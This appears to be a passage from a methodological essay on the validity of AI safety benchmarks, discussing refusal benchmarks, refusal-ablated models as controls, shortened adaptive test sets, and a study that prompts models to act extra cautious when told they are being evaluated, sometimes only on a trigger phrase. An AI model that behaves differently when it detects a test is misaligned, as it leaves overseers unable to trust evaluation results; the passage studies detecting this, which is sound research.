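HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked models in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated strongly and negatively with the hard part of OR-Bench, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A plain average of all the scores therefore partly cancels out the differences between models.

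More surprisingly, scores on Do-Not-Answer, which consists of requests that a model should refuse, grouped with those on TruthfulQA in a truthfulness factor that was almost independent of refusal strictness. Do-Not-Answer may still measure refusal, because the released models may all refuse its requests about equally often, so that other differences determine their ranking. A refusal-ablated model might still fail most of the items, and running one would test this much more directly than any analysis of the correlations.

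The scoring method may also have created part of the pattern. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which make up the third factor, are the only two of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by searching for set phrases. This method is crude, and the two benchmarks' scores could agree because it makes the same kinds of errors on both.

### Is there an unsafe model on the HELM panel?

None of the 81 models that Stewart and colleagues list has a name that marks it as uncensored, abliterated or helpful-only. They excluded six other models with incomplete results. None of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models has such a name either, although a few are community fine-tunes, such as Rocinante-12B and MythoMax, that may refuse less than most.

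However, some models on the HELM panel are far from safe. One is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the ordinary chat model that complied with 95% of harmful requests in Messenger's test. Others do badly on AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal rates of 25% for DBRX Instruct and 29% for Command R Plus, compared with 85% for Claude 3 Sonnet, which is also on the panel.

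These permissive models could serve as makeshift controls. If Mistral-7B passed 95% of SimpleSafetyTests, that would be a bad sign for the benchmark. If it passed 40% while most others passed nearly everything, the benchmark would clearly be responding to some difference between them. Using HELM results for 77 models, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team and ten scored 95% or lower. The next step would be to see whether the permissive models are among those ten, which anyone can check because Stanford publishes the item-level results.

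A permissive released model is a weaker control than a matched pair. Mistral-7B is smaller and older than most of the panel, and either difference might affect its score. The panel has two closer pairs, since it includes two sizes of IBM's Granite 4.0, each with and without the company's add-on safety filter, Guardian. Even without the filter, these are ordinary released models, so the pairs would test whether a benchmark detects a smaller change in safeguards.

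Adding a proper control would take little extra testing. Anthropic Red Team has 1,000 items, HarmBench 400 and SimpleSafetyTests 100, so a refusal-ablated model and its original would need to answer 3,000 prompts in total.

### Shortened benchmarks

The question matters more when researchers use released models to decide which items to keep. Spagliardi and colleagues used *adaptive testing*, which chooses each new item based on the model's answers so far, to find the smallest set of items that would rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items (99.9% fewer) were enough to reach a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full results. The method reached a correlation of at least 0.90 with at least 80% fewer items on five of the six benchmarks, all except SafetyBench.

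Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that about ten adaptively chosen items reproduce the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the hard part of OR-Bench with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. The ranking from the refusal strictness test correlated with the full ranking at 0.94, compared with 0.90 for 25 items chosen at random.

Both teams choose items largely by *Fisher information*, which measures how much an item's result narrows down a model's position:

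I = a² × P × (1 − P).

A request's information is largest when the model has about an even chance of passing. For example, a blunt request for bomb instructions might have a = 2 and b = −3, and a borderline request might have a = 1.5 and b = 0. A typical released model passes the first 99.8% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The information is about 0.01 for the blunt request and 0.56 for the borderline one, so the method would rank the borderline request far higher.

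If the formula holds, the remaining items would still flag an unsafe model. A model at −5 would fail the blunt request 98% of the time and the borderline one almost always, so it should score near zero on a short test of borderline items.

Items can divide released models for reasons unrelated to refusal, which can hide an unsafe model. Suppose 12 of the 25 items in a shortened HarmBench were copyright items. The refusal-ablated model from the earlier example had memorised few texts, so it would pass about 48% of the short test, compared with 30% of the full benchmark. The open-weight models on the HELM panel average 51% on the full HarmBench, so the ablated model would look typical of that group.

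Six items can also cover at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, and a model's answers in those are weak evidence of how it would answer in the others. This hardly matters for models that refuse about equally often on every subject. But editing a model can remove its refusals for cybercrime and leave most of its refusals for violence, and a six-item test could easily contain nothing about cybercrime.

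Neither team tested its shortened benchmarks on a model known to be unsafe. Both teams judged the benchmarks by how well they reproduced the full results for models held out from the same panel. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the items' estimated difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that a shortened test may not stay informative for future models. Both warnings apply to an unsafe model, which is an extreme case of a model unlike those on the panel.

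One solution is to add a few alarm items to every shortened test. If released models pass each of these items 99% of the time and a refusal-ablated model passes each 10% of the time, five items are enough to tell them apart. The ablated model would fail at least three of the five in 99% of tests, while a released model would do so in about one in 100,000, assuming the items are independent. Finding these items requires running an unsafe model on the full benchmark once.

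On HarmBench, random selection may be the better choice anyway. Spagliardi and colleagues' adaptive method needed 17 items to reach a correlation of 0.90, while 17 random items reached 0.92. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adaptive selection did better on HarmBench with only ten items, but with 50 items, random selection was at least as accurate on five of their eight benchmarks. Random selection also tends to keep easy items, including those that every released model passes, in the same proportion as in the full benchmark.

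### A control for the statistical method

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did use positive controls, but in work on detecting models that behave more cautiously than usual during a test. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as careful as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for the harm category in which they were weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

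The first detection method looks for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of runs with a trigger. It caught only 35% of runs where the model was cautious throughout, because their results look like those of a safer model. Comparing the model's estimated position with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs.

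The controls exposed a weakness in the first method that ordinary models would not have revealed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that prompted models may be easier to catch than models that scheme on their own. But the method now has a known detection rate for at least one kind of misbehaviour, whereas the shortened benchmarks have none.

### How often benchmark makers test validity

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Their main findings don't include how many benchmark makers tested a model known to be unsafe. The nearest figure is that 38% of the benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. This is a much weaker requirement than testing an unsafe model, because a benchmark can take its definition of harm from a law and still use a judge that misses most harmful answers.

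Other figures suggest that checks on validity are uncommon. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Yu and colleagues single out MEDFAIR as an exception because it links its fairness scores to established clinical measures. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

Benchmark makers also neglect controls that don't require an unsafe model. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that always answering "unsafe" on R-Judge scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Under balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the same strategy scores 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

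Yu and colleagues offer a detailed checklist for designers of safety benchmarks. It includes reporting confidence intervals, measuring agreement between raters, and testing whether scores change with the random seed, the wording of the prompts or the version of the judge. A benchmark that gave every model 93% could meet all of these requirements. The checklist does not include running the benchmark on a model known to be unsafe.
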